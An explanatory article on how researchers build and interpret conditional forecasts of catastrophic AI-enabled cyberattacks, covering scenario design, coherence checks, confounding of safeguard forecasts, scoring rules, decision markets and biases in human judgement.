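# Conditional forecasts of catastrophic cyber risk from AI

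## What a conditional forecast of cyber risk asks

A conditional forecast is a probability given on the assumption that a stated condition holds. A forecaster might put the chance of a flood this year at 5%, but at 90% if the dam fails. Researchers studying risks from artificial intelligence (AI) use conditional forecasts to ask how likely a very damaging cyberattack would be if AI reached a certain level of skill, and how much a given safeguard would lower that chance. They put these questions to cybersecurity specialists, people with good forecasting records and, more recently, AI models. Much of the work comes from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which builds on the research of its chief scientist, Philip Tetlock. *About FRI* lists conditional policy forecasts among the institute's main activities.

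Let A be the outcome, such as a cyberattack that does $10 billion of damage, and C the condition, such as AI that can write top-grade attack code. Then P(A|C), the probability of A given C, equals P(A and C) divided by P(C), as long as P(C) is greater than zero.

In an invented example, next year has 1,000 equally likely versions. C holds in 200 of them, and the attack happens in 20 of those 200, so P(A|C) is 10%. The attack also happens in 40 of the other 800, or 5%. Across all 1,000 it happens in 60, so the unconditional forecast is 6%. The 10% figure does not measure how likely C is. It would be the same if C held in only 20 versions and the attack happened in two of them.

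A conditional forecast is not very informative until it is compared with another probability, called the comparator. The risk ratio is the probability under the condition divided by the probability under the comparator. Here the ratio is 2 if the comparator is a world without C, and about 1.7 if the comparator is the unconditional forecast, which already includes some chance of C. Both ratios are correct, but a reader who sees only "the risk doubles" cannot tell which comparator was used.

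### From a worry to a question

The prediction that "AI will make hacking worse" is too vague for anyone to prove wrong. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, discusses a similar warning, that some country may soon face a currency crisis, and recalls Tetlock's remedy, which is to tie the forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. A testable forecast about hacking also requires a measure and a deadline, along with several other decisions.

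A conditional forecast of cyber risk has to define the outcome precisely. For example, a threshold of $10 billion could apply to a year's total losses from cybercrime or to the losses from a single attack. Annual losses have already passed that threshold. The FBI reported nearly $21 billion in the United States for 2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026). *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms* (Halstead and Righetti, 2026), a study for the non-profit research organisation GovAI, considers single attacks instead. Worms are malicious programs that spread from one computer to the next without the attacker having to break into each. The study covers only worms that wipe, encrypt or corrupt data on a large number of machines. It excludes spying, theft of trade secrets and attacks that cause physical damage, so a low probability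 of a worm would not mean a low probability of cyber catastrophe.

Forecasts also differ in whether AI must have caused the event. Halstead and Righetti asked about any worm that reached the threshold, whether or not its makers used AI, and isolated AI's contribution by comparing their scenarios. FRI asked its panel about catastrophes directly caused by AI, so each respondent had to judge causation as well as likelihood.

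The next element is the severity threshold, the amount of harm at which the answer changes from no to yes. It can be set in deaths, money or either, and accepting either can raise the probability. A LessWrong post, *probability of ai caused disaster*, compares two questions from forecasting sites. One has a threshold of 1,000,000 deaths or $100 billion of damage, and the other asks whether an AI disaster will kill at least 100,000 people before 2029. The first drew the higher probability, although its death threshold is ten times larger. The post attributes this to the first question counting harm from people misusing AI and allowing economic damage alone to meet the threshold.

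A forecast must also specify a time window, because the probability depends on the window's length. An event with a steady 2% chance each year has roughly a 10% chance over five years and a 40% chance over 25.

The condition itself is usually a capability scenario, a stated level of AI ability that forecasters must assume. "AI gets better at hacking" will not do, because each respondent will picture a different AI. Halstead and Righetti wrote theirs as a test result, which they call Elite Exploit Uplift. Uplift means the increase in what an attacker can do because of access to an AI model. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a flaw in software, and an "elite" exploit, in their definition, has four properties:

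- it infects a machine without the user clicking on or opening anything;
- it lets the attacker run any code from a distance;
- it gives the attacker at least an administrator's control;
- it works against more than 10 million systems.

Respondents had to suppose that a study at the end of 2025 had found that access to frontier AI lets 25% of moderately skilled hackers, each working alone and full time, develop such an exploit within three months. Changing 25% to 1%, or "moderately skilled" to "state-employed", would change the number of new attackers in the scenario by orders of magnitude.

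Other studies use much broader conditions. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a standing panel that answers successive waves of questions, received a slow scenario, in which AI is a capable assistant to human workers, and a rapid one, in which AI matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. A condition can also be a score, for example on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines a model's results on many benchmarks (standard tests) into a single measure of general ability. Broad scenarios cover more of what might matter, including effects on defenders and on politics, but each respondent has to imagine more of the details.

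The harm a model can do depends on who can use it, so the question must specify how developers release it. Halstead and Righetti assume by default an open-weight release with no safeguards, so anyone can download the model's trained parameters and run it beyond the developer's control. Their headline estimates depend on this strong assumption. They then vary it with two mitigation scenarios, in which forecasters must assume that certain safeguards or policies are in force. In the first, the developer keeps the model on its own servers, trains it to refuse harmful requests and takes measures against users who try to trick it into complying. In the second, vetted defenders get the unrestricted model four months before everyone else.

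A conditional forecast also needs a comparator and a resolution rule. Halstead and Righetti use a world with no further improvements in AI as their comparator. The resolution rule specifies what evidence will settle the answer, and a strict rule can exclude events that many people would count. FRI asked its LEAP panel when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic, an AI developer, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The order did not count under the rule because Anthropic had already released both models. Worm damage needs an even more careful rule. Halstead and Righetti found many published estimates of past losses unreliable, so two competent analysts could put the same attack on opposite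 sides of $10 billion.

With every part filled in, the worry about hacking might read as follows. The wording is an illustration modelled on the GovAI study, not a question that anyone has put to a panel:

> Suppose that by 31 December 2026 a controlled study finds that a frontier AI model enables 25% of moderately skilled hackers, working alone for three months, to develop elite exploits, and that anyone can download the model without safeguards. What is the probability that at least one data-damaging worm released in 2027 causes $10 billion or more in economic damage within twelve months, as estimated by a named panel of economists?

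The forecaster answers the same question a second time assuming that AI does not improve after 2026, and a third time assuming that defenders get the four-month head start. Dividing the first answer by the second gives the risk ratio for the capability. Comparing the first and third answers shows how much the forecaster expects the head start to change the risk. The answers are hard to score because at most one of the three scenarios will happen.

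### Why forecasters condition at all

AI companies already test their models for hacking skill, but the results measure skill, such as the number of flaws found or exercises completed, rather than harm. Halstead and Righetti point out that it is hard to know whether a weak result means that a model is safe, or a strong one that it is too risky. The harm also depends on how many people would want to attack, what other skills they would need and how quickly defenders repair their systems. In a conditional forecast, people assume a given test result and estimate the harm. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), also from FRI, used this approach in biology. It asked about epidemics with more than 100,000 deaths, on the assumption that AI had matched expert teams on a virology test. A risk model can also connect test results to harm, by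 breaking the harm into estimated parts such as the number of attackers, their attempts, their chance of success and the damage. Barrett, Murray and colleagues (2025) built nine such models for cyberattacks, with uplift as a function of AI benchmark performance.

Past events provide little data for these forecasts. Insurers can price car accidents because there are millions of them, but Halstead and Righetti find only two recent worms on the scale that matters here, both from 2017: WannaCry, which they estimate cost about $1 billion, and NotPetya, at about $10 billion. A base rate for $10 billion worms would rest on one event. Worms were far more common between 1998 and 2005, when individual hackers regularly launched them, but cybersecurity was much weaker then. Neither period included AI that could write exploits, so even a longer record would not cover the condition the forecast assumes.

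The most practical reason to make forecasts conditional is that they help people make decisions. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance of happening does little to help a decision-maker judge whether a particular course of action would change that chance. They therefore recommend building forecasts around conditional questions. Someone deciding whether to publish a model's weights can do more with two probabilities, one for each choice, than with a single figure for the overall danger. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* makes the same case, calling conditional questions more exciting because they bear directly on policy, though a conditional answer is not automatically a causal one.

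A condition is useful only if learning its outcome would change the forecast. An AI's test result, for example, is uninformative if a forecaster would give the same probability of catastrophe whether or not the AI passed. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried out a procedure for finding more informative conditions. Experts draw up simplified networks of linked questions, and the researchers measure how informative each question is.

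Some critics think these forecasts lend false authority to guesses. The essay *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* argues that published probabilities of human extinction from AI do not come from any validated model or method, and that policymakers should know this when they hear one. The essay supports quantitative forecasting in general, and one of its writers advises the LEAP panel. The criticism is strongest for the most extreme outcomes, which have no precedent. It is weaker for a $10 billion worm, because forecasters can at least reason from NotPetya, though one case is not enough to validate a method.

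### Whose probabilities they are

The numbers come from elicitation, a structured procedure for obtaining probabilities from people or models. Most studies of people draw on experts and superforecasters. Experts know a relevant subject, such as malware, AI or risk management, but may never have had their probabilities checked against events. Superforecasters are generalists with a record of accuracy in forecasting tournaments. They are used to working with probabilities but may know little about exploits, and their record comes mainly from short-range questions because researchers cannot wait decades for results. Halstead and Righetti surveyed both groups and gave them an early version of the report to read, so everyone had the same facts but also the same framing.

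Many studies gather answers in rounds. In the Delphi method, participants give estimates and reasons, see the others' anonymous answers, and may then revise their own. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), an MIT-led study, used three rounds with 272 experts. Anonymity reduces the influence of rank and majority opinion. The rounds also clear up disagreements that are only about definitions, which is important in this field. Sarma and colleagues report that in surveys on when AI will match humans, a change of framing can move the answer by ten to fifteen years even when the definition stays the same.

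Delphi rounds cannot make up for a vague scenario. Saeri and colleagues asked their experts to compare "business as usual" with a world of "pragmatic and cost-effective" efforts against AI risks. They kept the second description brief to avoid anchoring the experts on figures that meant little to them. They acknowledge that, as a result, different experts may have imagined different policies.

Most of these studies summarize a group's view with the median, the middle answer when all the answers are put in order. If five people say 1%, 2%, 3%, 5% and 60%, the median is 3% and the mean is 14.2%. The median keeps one very alarmed or very complacent respondent from setting the result, but it also hides that anyone gave an extreme answer. FRI and GovAI report medians. Saeri and colleagues report means, so their figures would differ somewhat from the others even if each group of respondents held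 the same mix of views.

### What counts as catastrophic

The main studies draw the line in very different places.

| Study | Severity threshold | Time window |
|---|---|---|
| Halstead and Righetti (GovAI) | $10 billion in economic damage from one worm | The year 2026 |
| Saeri and colleagues (MIT-led Delphi) | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation | Late 2025 to late 2030 |
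| AIRO, one threshold of several | Harm equivalent to 100,000 deaths or $220 billion | Several horizons |
| Forecasting Research Institute (LEAP) | Loss of over a tenth of humanity within five years | By 2030, 2050 and 2100 |

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)* (2026) describes a dashboard on which a group of AI models issues new risk forecasts every week. The forecasts cover various severities, and some are conditional on faster or slower AI progress. Harford's range of severities runs from a thousand deaths or a billion pounds in losses to the deaths of a tenth of the world's population. Harford sees an advantage in the lower end because people can observe smaller losses, which may provide evidence about larger ones.

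Laws and company policies use different thresholds for catastrophic harm. Halstead and Righetti note that California's SB 53, a law on frontier AI, uses $1 billion of economic harm, while OpenAI tracks capabilities that could cause more than $100 billion. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), the computer scientist Stephen Casper defines a major AI-enabled terrorist event as one that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. He says that he and his co-authors borrowed these thresholds from frontier AI laws. LEAP's second, lower threshold also starts at 50 deaths, but its financial alternative is $100 billion, a hundred times Casper's figure. The financial threshold is the one that matters for cyberattacks, which mostly destroy money and data and seldom kill.

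Forecasts that use different thresholds cannot be compared directly. A worm that did $150 billion of damage and killed nobody would be a catastrophe in the first two rows of the table but not in the last two. NotPetya, at about $10 billion, would only just reach the first threshold, and on the scale that Saeri and colleagues use, its cost falls in the "severe" band, below "catastrophic". Their probability also covers a category that combines cyberattacks with biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, so it is not a forecast of cyber risk alone. If one study gives 10% and another 1%, the respondents may therefore not disagree. Risk ratios are a little easier to compare, since each is calculated within a single study, but they also depend on the threshold. AI that doubles the chance of a $10 billion worm need not double the chance of a $100 billion one.

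## What a conditional probability can and cannot show

Forecasters in these studies usually answer several linked questions, and the laws of probability limit which combinations of answers are consistent. Researchers can therefore check part of a conditional forecast without waiting for an attack. It is much harder to tell whether the forecast shows the effect of a safeguard, or to score it years later.

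### Checking answers against each other

The main check is the law of total probability. Since C either holds or does not,

P(A) = P(C) × P(A|C) + P(not C) × P(A|not C)

The unconditional forecast is an average of the two conditional ones, weighted by how likely each branch is. In the earlier example with 1,000 versions of next year, 0.2 × 10% plus 0.8 × 5% gives 6%.

By the law of total probability, the overall probability of an attack, P(A), is a weighted average of its probability if C holds and its probability if C does not, so it must lie between the two. Someone who puts the risk at 10% if C holds, 5% if it does not and 3% overall has made a mistake. An overall figure of 7% is possible, but only if C has a 40% chance of holding, so a forecaster who separately put C at 20% would have to change at least one answer. The law also limits how much a likely condition can raise the risk. If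 C has a 50% chance of holding, P(A|C) can be at most twice P(A), so a forecaster who gives an attack a 2% chance overall cannot give it more than 4% under C.

Passing these checks does not make a forecast accurate. A forecaster whose three attack probabilities are all ten times too high will pass.

The checks apply to individuals, and can fail for a group's medians even when every member is consistent. In this invented panel, each forecaster's row obeys the law:

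| Forecaster | Chance of C | Attack if C | Attack if not C | Attack overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 90% | 10% | 1% | 9.1% |
| Second | 10% | 20% | 8% | 9.2% |
| Third | 50% | 4% | 1% | 2.5% |
| Median | 50% | 10% | 1% | 9.1% |

The first three medians imply an overall risk of 5.5%, well below the 9.1% in the last column. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar mismatch in their study of AI extinction risk. The probabilities in their summary diagram come from group averages and do not reproduce the scores they calculated person by person.

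The law of total probability also requires a comparator that covers every case in which C fails. "No further AI progress", the comparator in the GovAI worm study, covers only a few of them. In many others, AI improves but falls short of the assumed test result, perhaps because it helps 10% of moderately skilled hackers when the condition requires 25%. Suppose a forecaster gives a 1% chance to no further progress, 20% to the test result and 79% to these intermediate cases. She puts the risk of an attack at 2% with no further progress and 10% given the test result. Her overall forecast then depends mostly on the risk in the intermediate cases, which nobody has asked her to estimate. If that risk is 4%, the overall risk is 5.2%. If it is 12%, perhaps because AI has become dangerous in some other way, the overall risk is 11.5%, which is higher than both of her stated answers but still consistent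 with them. To check whether a forecaster's answers are consistent, researchers would also have to ask about the risk in the intermediate cases and the probability of each of the three outcomes.

With a 4% risk in worlds between a freeze and the test result, the risk ratio for the result is five compared with a freeze, but only about 2.5 compared with all worlds where the result does not occur. The larger ratio measures the effect of a whole stretch of AI progress.

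If AI progress really stopped next month, the likely reason would be something drastic, such as a war or a worldwide ban, which would itself affect the risk of cyberattacks. Respondents are presumably meant to ignore that and imagine today's AI in an otherwise normal year. Imagining such a change to the world is different from learning that it has happened.

### A safeguard that appears to raise the risk

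The difference matters most for mitigation scenarios. Suppose, in another invented example, that the world is alarming with probability 0.3 and calm with probability 0.7. In the alarming world, criminals are already getting a lot of help from AI, so developers are worried and adopt a certain safeguard with probability 0.8. In the calm world, they adopt it with probability 0.1. Without the safeguard, the chance of a catastrophic attack is 20% in the alarming world and 4% in the calm one. The safeguard halves both figures, to 10% and 2%.

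Out of 10,000 possible histories, the expected numbers are:

| World | Safeguard | Histories | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alarming | Adopted | 2,400 | 240 |
| Alarming | Not adopted | 600 | 120 |
| Calm | Adopted | 700 | 14 |
| Calm | Not adopted | 6,300 | 252 |

An attack occurs in 254 of the 3,100 histories in which developers adopt the safeguard (about 8.2%) and in 372 of the 6,900 in which they do not (about 5.4%). A well-informed forecaster should therefore give a higher probability of attack with the safeguard than without it, even though the safeguard halves the risk in both worlds. The attack rate is higher with the safeguard because 77% of those histories are alarming, compared with 9% of the histories without it.

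If someone imposes the safeguard in all 10,000 histories, there are 300 attacks in the alarming world and 140 in the calm one, a risk of 4.4%. If nobody adopts it, there are 600 and 280, a risk of 8.8%. Statisticians write these risks as P(A|do(S)) and P(A|do(not S)), where S is the safeguard and "do" marks an intervention. Imposing the safeguard therefore halves the risk, even though the observed conditional risk is about 1.5 times as high with the safeguard as without it.

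The state of the world is a confounder here because it influences both the safeguard and the attack. *Prediction Markets are Confounded* gives an example in which the survival of North Korea's leader affects both who wins a US election and whether the country suffers a nuclear attack. A market would then link the winner to the attack even if the winner had no influence on it. In a medical example, Dynomight notes in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* that people with high vitamin D levels are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that the vitamin itself does little.

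Coherence checks cannot detect confounding. The observed forecasts of 8.2% and 5.4%, weighted by 0.31 and 0.69, still average to the correct overall risk of 6.3%. They are also the right numbers for some purposes. An insurer who learns only that developers have adopted the safeguard should raise its estimate to 8.2%, but a government deciding whether to require the safeguard needs to compare 4.4% with 8.8%.

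Confounding is likely in questions about AI safeguards because developers have information that forecasters lack, such as unpublished test results. If a company restricts access to a model, that is evidence that the model is dangerous. A forecast of the risk "if the company restricts access" therefore reflects both this evidence and the effect of the restriction.

One remedy is to ask forecasters to suppose that a court ruling, unrelated to the current threat, forces every developer to adopt the safeguard tomorrow. Adoption is then not evidence about the threat, so a forecaster keeps the original weights of 0.3 and 0.7 and arrives at 4.4%. But the answer now depends on the forecaster's own beliefs about what causes what, and it can't be checked against events unless such a ruling happens. Forecasters may also treat the safeguard as a sign of danger despite the instruction.

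Researchers can instead ask about each world separately. The forecaster would give 10% and 20% for the alarming world and 2% and 4% for the calm one, and the researchers would combine these using the weights 0.3 and 0.7. This method accounts only for common causes that somebody has thought of, and the number of combinations to ask about doubles with each yes-or-no factor, reaching 1,024 with ten factors.

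Random assignment is the most reliable solution. If a fair coin decides whether developers adopt the safeguard, 30% of the histories in each group are alarming, and the ordinary conditional forecasts become 4.4% with the safeguard and 8.8% without it. Whichever forecast applies can later be checked against what happens. However, in this example, withholding the safeguard because of a coin flip adds 4.4 percentage points to the risk of a catastrophe, which few governments would accept for the sake of better forecasts.

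### Scoring a forecast when its condition may fail

A scoring rule assigns a number to a forecast based on the reported probability and the outcome. Wang and Pfeiffer (2021), in *Securities Based Decision Markets*, define a rule as proper if forecasters maximise their expected payoff by reporting what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a lower expected payoff. The Brier score, a common example, is a penalty equal to the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Someone who believes that the risk is 10% expects a penalty of 0.0900 for reporting 10%, 0.0925 for reporting 5% and 0.1000 for reporting 20%.

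A conditional forecast can be checked only if its condition comes true. Chen and Kash's *Information Elicitation for Decision Making* gives the example of television shows, where only the show that airs gets an audience figure. The standard practice is to void a question whose condition fails, so that no forecaster gains or loses by it. Counting it as "no attack" would be a mistake, because forecasters would then do best to report the probability that C holds and an attack happens. In the example with 1,000 versions of next year, that probability is 2%, while P(A|C) is 10%.

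Voiding a question when its condition fails keeps honest answers optimal as long as the forecaster cannot influence whether the condition holds, because it shrinks the expected penalty for every answer by the same factor. However, questions about rarely chosen policies produce very few scores. Suppose researchers ask 100 questions about safeguards, each with a 5% chance of adoption, and attacks follow 8% of adoptions. They can expect to score five answers and see 0.4 attacks. They would need about 2,500 questions to expect ten attacks.

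The few answers that get scored are also unrepresentative. In the example of the two worlds, forecasts that assume the safeguard would mostly be scored in alarming worlds, so a good record on them would be weak evidence that a forecaster could judge the same safeguard in a calm world.

Many cyber forecasts depend on the same unknown facts, such as how fast AI improves, so even a long list of scores is less informative than it looks. An appendix to *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) illustrates this with coins. A hidden fair coin determines whether every later flip has a two-thirds or a one-third chance of heads. Before seeing any flips, a forecaster with no other information should say 50% for each, which gives the best expected score averaged over both cases. But someone who always says two-thirds has a better expected score if that happens to be the true chance,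 and the same goes for someone who always says one-third. A panellist who tops a ranking of cyber forecasts may likewise have assumed fast AI progress and been right about that one thing.

When the outcome won't be known in time to score forecasts against it, researchers can score forecasters against each other. *Improving judgments of existential risk* proposes reciprocal scoring, in which top forecasters try to predict one another's judgements. The method works for questions about imposed safeguards, even though events may never settle them. But it rewards forecasters for matching one another, so it cannot expose an error they all share.

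### Markets that try to guide decisions

In 1999 the economist Robin Hanson proposed decision markets, in which people bet on what will happen under each option before someone chooses between them. He later called government by such markets futarchy. In his 2002 talk *Conditional Markets*, Hanson explains how to calculate conditional probabilities from the prices of contracts on war and troop movements. One contract pays $1 if the government moves troops and war follows, and another pays $1 if it moves troops at all. Dividing the first price by the second gives the probability of war if troops move. A matching pair of contracts gives the probability of war if they stay.

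For the hypothetical safeguard, a contract on "adopted and attacked" should cost about 2.5 cents and a contract on "adopted" 31 cents, which implies an 8.2% chance of attack if the safeguard is adopted. The contracts on "not adopted and attacked" and "not adopted", at 3.7 and 69 cents, imply a 5.4% chance if it is not. A government that picked the option with the lower probability would reject a safeguard that halves the risk.

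Traders can also have an incentive to distort the forecasts, even without a confounder. Suppose a regulator will pick whichever of two safeguards has the lower forecast risk. The market puts the risk at 5% under safeguard X and 10% under safeguard Y. The last trader agrees about X but knows the risk under Y is 30%. If she corrects only the forecast for Y, the regulator picks X and she earns nothing, because the bets on Y are void. She does better to correct Y to 30% and also push X up to 31%. The regulator then picks Y, which carries six times the risk of X. She collects the reward for her correction, and her false report about X costs her nothing. *Manipulation in Conditional Decision Markets* explains that decision markets allow this kind of costless manipulation because trades on rejected options have no financial consequences.

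Economists and computer scientists have worked out how far better payments can help. *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma* (2026) summarises the results. In 2010 Othman and Sandholm proved that experts can have a reason to misreport when their forecasts drive the decision. Chen and co-authors later found the way out, which is to give every option some chance of selection and increase the payments for unlikely options. Wang and Pfeiffer write the payment as

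(1/φ) × (score of the new forecast − score of the old forecast)

where φ is the probability that the decision rule picks the option in question. An option with a 5% chance therefore pays 20 times the normal amount. In expectation φ cancels out, so traders earn as much as they would if each option had its own ordinary prediction market. The trader in the example still expects to gain 0.04 points on the Brier scale by correcting Y, but now expects to lose 0.068 by lying about X.

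This solution assumes that traders care only about their average payoff and trust the regulator to choose at random. It also requires the regulator to sometimes pick the worse option. That may be acceptable when choosing between two advertising campaigns, but a 5% chance of deliberately releasing a dangerous model without a safeguard would be hard to defend, and a 0.1% chance would require multiplying payments by 1,000.

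*Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) describes the alternative of asking a single expert to recommend an action and aligning the expert's reward with the decision-maker's interests. According to *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, Oesterheld and Conitzer showed that such an expert has an incentive to be truthful only about the expected value of the recommended option, so a regulator would not get the full set of probabilities for comparing safeguards.

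Experts can also answer strategically in surveys without payments. An expert who wants a safeguard adopted can exaggerate the risk of going without it. If the government then adopts the safeguard, nobody can score the exaggerated figure.

### The dispute over causal estimates

Hanson and his critics agree that conditional prices can differ from causal effects, but disagree about how often this happens and how easily a market's designers can prevent it.

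Dynomight makes the case against such markets with two coins. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. Coin B is a trick coin, with a 59% chance of always landing heads and a 41% chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher contract price, pay $1 for heads and refund all bets on the other coin. A is the better coin to flip, but a contract on B is worth more because its buyers will win if other traders discover that it always lands heads, and will get their money back if the price falls because traders discover that it always lands tails.

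Bolton Bailey ran this as a real experiment, revealing the nature of coin B 24 hours before the close. Hanson's *Futarchy's Minor Flaw* quotes Dynomight's account, in which traders bid B far above A before the reveal, but the closing prices did reflect the causal chances. Hanson accepts that the early prices were biased. He attributes the bias to a sequence in which traders set prices, new information arrives, and someone decides only after that. He advises avoiding that sequence by announcing the time of the decision just beforehand and letting people with inside information trade. If the right time to decide is uncertain, the market can include "wait" as an option at each step.

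Dynomight also offers a proof that no payout formula can fix the problem if the market cancels all bets when its price ends below a set level. Two traders may agree completely about what happens when the bets go ahead, but disagree about what would happen if the organisers acted in the cases where the market cancels them. No payout depends on those cases, so both traders should bid the same amount despite their different beliefs. This does not contradict the solution in Wang and Pfeiffer's paper, where every option has some chance of selection, so all of the traders' relevant beliefs can be tested. Dynomight accepts that remedies exist but says that all have drawbacks, and recommends treating conditional markets like observational statistics.

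The amount of randomness needed depends on who makes the decision. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson suggests randomly rejecting about 5% of the changes that a market would otherwise accept. That could work well when prices determine the decision, because nearly all rejections of changes the market favours would be random. It works poorly when officials act on information that traders lack. Applying 5% random rejection to the developers in the safeguard example would raise the forecast without the safeguard only from 5.4% to 5.6%, while the causal figure is 8.8%.

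*Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* considers letting a coin flip decide a share of all cases, for or against. If the coin decided 5% of cases, the forecasts in the safeguard example would be 7.9% with the safeguard and 5.5% without, still in the wrong order. It would have to decide more than a third of cases to correct the order. Bets could instead count only in cases the coin decides, which in principle gives causal estimates. The post objects that this makes manipulation cheap. If bets count only 1% of the time and officials usually follow the prices anyway, a contractor could afford to risk about 160 times the value of a government contract to keep its own price high.

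The post also argues that confounding can arise even when officials have no secret information. Its example is a wasteful bronze bull in Times Square. If traders believe a society builds such things only in good times, approval becomes a sign of prosperity, and the market may approve the statue even though everyone knows it does slight harm.

There is little evidence from real organisations. In the 2000s Ford ran conditional markets on whether customers would like proposed car features if the company tested them. Features with low or middling prices did worse than their prices implied, and *Futarchy is parasitic on what it tries to govern* suggests that traders took a decision to test a feature as a sign of its quality. But Cowgill and Zitzewitz, the economists who studied the markets, learned that some of the features never reached customers and that Ford may have unwound those markets instead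 of settling them at zero, which could explain the apparent optimism. Hanson thinks serious bias is rare because, in a simple model, only some patterns of uncertainty reverse the market's advice. He wrote that he hoped to run laboratory experiments.

Hanson's conditions are difficult to meet for forecasts about AI safeguards. Developers often cannot share the test results they base their decisions on, and neither they nor governments usually announce a cutoff after which they will ignore new information. Unless the question specifies that the policy is imposed or chosen at random, it is safer to read a conditional forecast as a prediction about the kind of world in which the policy is adopted.

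### Choosing what to condition on

A condition can be useful as a warning sign even if it has no causal effect. To compare possible warning signs, researchers calculate how much each would be expected to reduce uncertainty about the final outcome. They call this the value of information (VOI). Dai, Piao and colleagues (2026), in *CruxBench*, define it as

VOI = H(p) − q × H(p₁) − (1 − q) × H(p₀)

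Here p is the current probability of the outcome, q is the probability that the condition holds, and p₁ and p₀ are the probabilities of the outcome if it does and does not hold. H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty:

H(x) = −x log₂ x − (1 − x) log₂(1 − x)

Entropy is zero when x is 0 or 1, and reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%.

If an outcome has a current probability of 6%, H(p) is about 0.327 bits. The condition from the earlier example has a 20% chance of holding, and the outcome's probability is 10% if it holds and 5% if it doesn't. Its VOI is 0.327 − 0.2 × 0.469 − 0.8 × 0.286, or about 0.0045 bits. A second condition would raise the outcome's probability to 60% but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of holding. Its VOI is about 0.0015 bits, a third of the first condition's. A risk ratio would rank the second condition higher because it ignores how likely each condition is.

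The maximum VOI is H(p), the value of learning the outcome itself. This maximum is small for people who are already nearly certain, so McCaslin and colleagues divide each person's VOI by that person's maximum. The first condition above scores 1.4% on this measure and the second about 0.5%.

Their conditional trees project applied this to the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. In interviews of about an hour, 21 experts and three superforecasters named events that they thought were at least 10% likely and would greatly change their forecasts. The researchers turned these into 75 precise questions. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how their extinction forecasts would change if it did or didn't happen. For comparison, the researchers took popular AI questions from two forecasting platforms.

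Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones (p = 0.025). The best question overall was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffectual. It scored 6.3% of the maximum, meaning that its answer would be expected to remove only about 6% of the uncertainty. The best platform question scored 0.28%.

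These results come from only eight raters, some of whose forecasts were snap judgements. The scores also depend on people's predictions of how they would change their minds, which may be wrong. McCaslin and colleagues propose to check this as the questions begin to resolve in 2030. They have also opened four of the most informative questions to the public on the forecasting site Metaculus, each paired with the question about extinction.

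The links in the trees do not have to be causal, and the interviewers did not ask whether they were. A high score therefore identifies something worth watching, but not necessarily worth changing. In the safeguard example, news that developers had adopted the safeguard would raise the forecast of an attack from 6.3% to 8.2%. Adoption would be a valid warning sign, even though preventing it would make attacks more likely.

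Dai and colleagues estimate VOI from market prices rather than from people's predictions about how their own views would change. They had AI models propose a question about each of 293 events on the betting site Polymarket, then compared the market's average price in the 24 hours before and after the answer became known. They cannot calculate the VOI of a single question, because the price under the other answer remains unknown, but the average size of the updates over many questions gives an unbiased estimate. Unrelated news can also move prices, so they included a baseline with random timing, which the strongest models beat only narrowly. The method needs busy markets and questions that resolve soon, and there are few of either for catastrophic cyberattacks.

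## Experiments on how people judge scenarios

A forecaster's answers can obey all the laws of probability and still rest on poor judgement. Experiments on judgement show where people tend to go wrong and which procedures help. Most of this evidence comes from politics, medicine, ecology and everyday life, and much of it from geopolitical forecasting tournaments that IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, sponsored from 2011 to 2015. According to *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, one team in those tournaments studied over a million forecasts of more than 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. None of the experiments below covered AI-enabled cyberattacks, so they suggest which errors to expect in such forecasts but not how large the errors will be.

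### Detail can make an event seem likelier

Adding a detail to the description of an event can never make the event more probable. Any year in which an AI-written worm does $10 billion of damage is also a year in which some worm does $10 billion of damage. People who give the more detailed version a higher probability commit the conjunction error.

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, tested for this error among 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The researchers ran similar tests on 245 students in Canada. Everyone chose from nine probabilities,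 from "less than .01%" to "50% or more", and saw only one version of each problem. The table gives the geometric means of the answers.

| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Respondents | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet break in relations | Russian invasion of Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| 30% fall in US oil consumption | Dramatic rise in oil prices | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
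| Flood that drowns over 1,000 people in North America | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

The forecasters gave the invasion scenario more than three times the probability of the break alone, although it had to be less likely. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people find it more natural to judge how likely a break would be if Russia invaded than how likely both events are. The first probability is high, which raises their estimate of the second.

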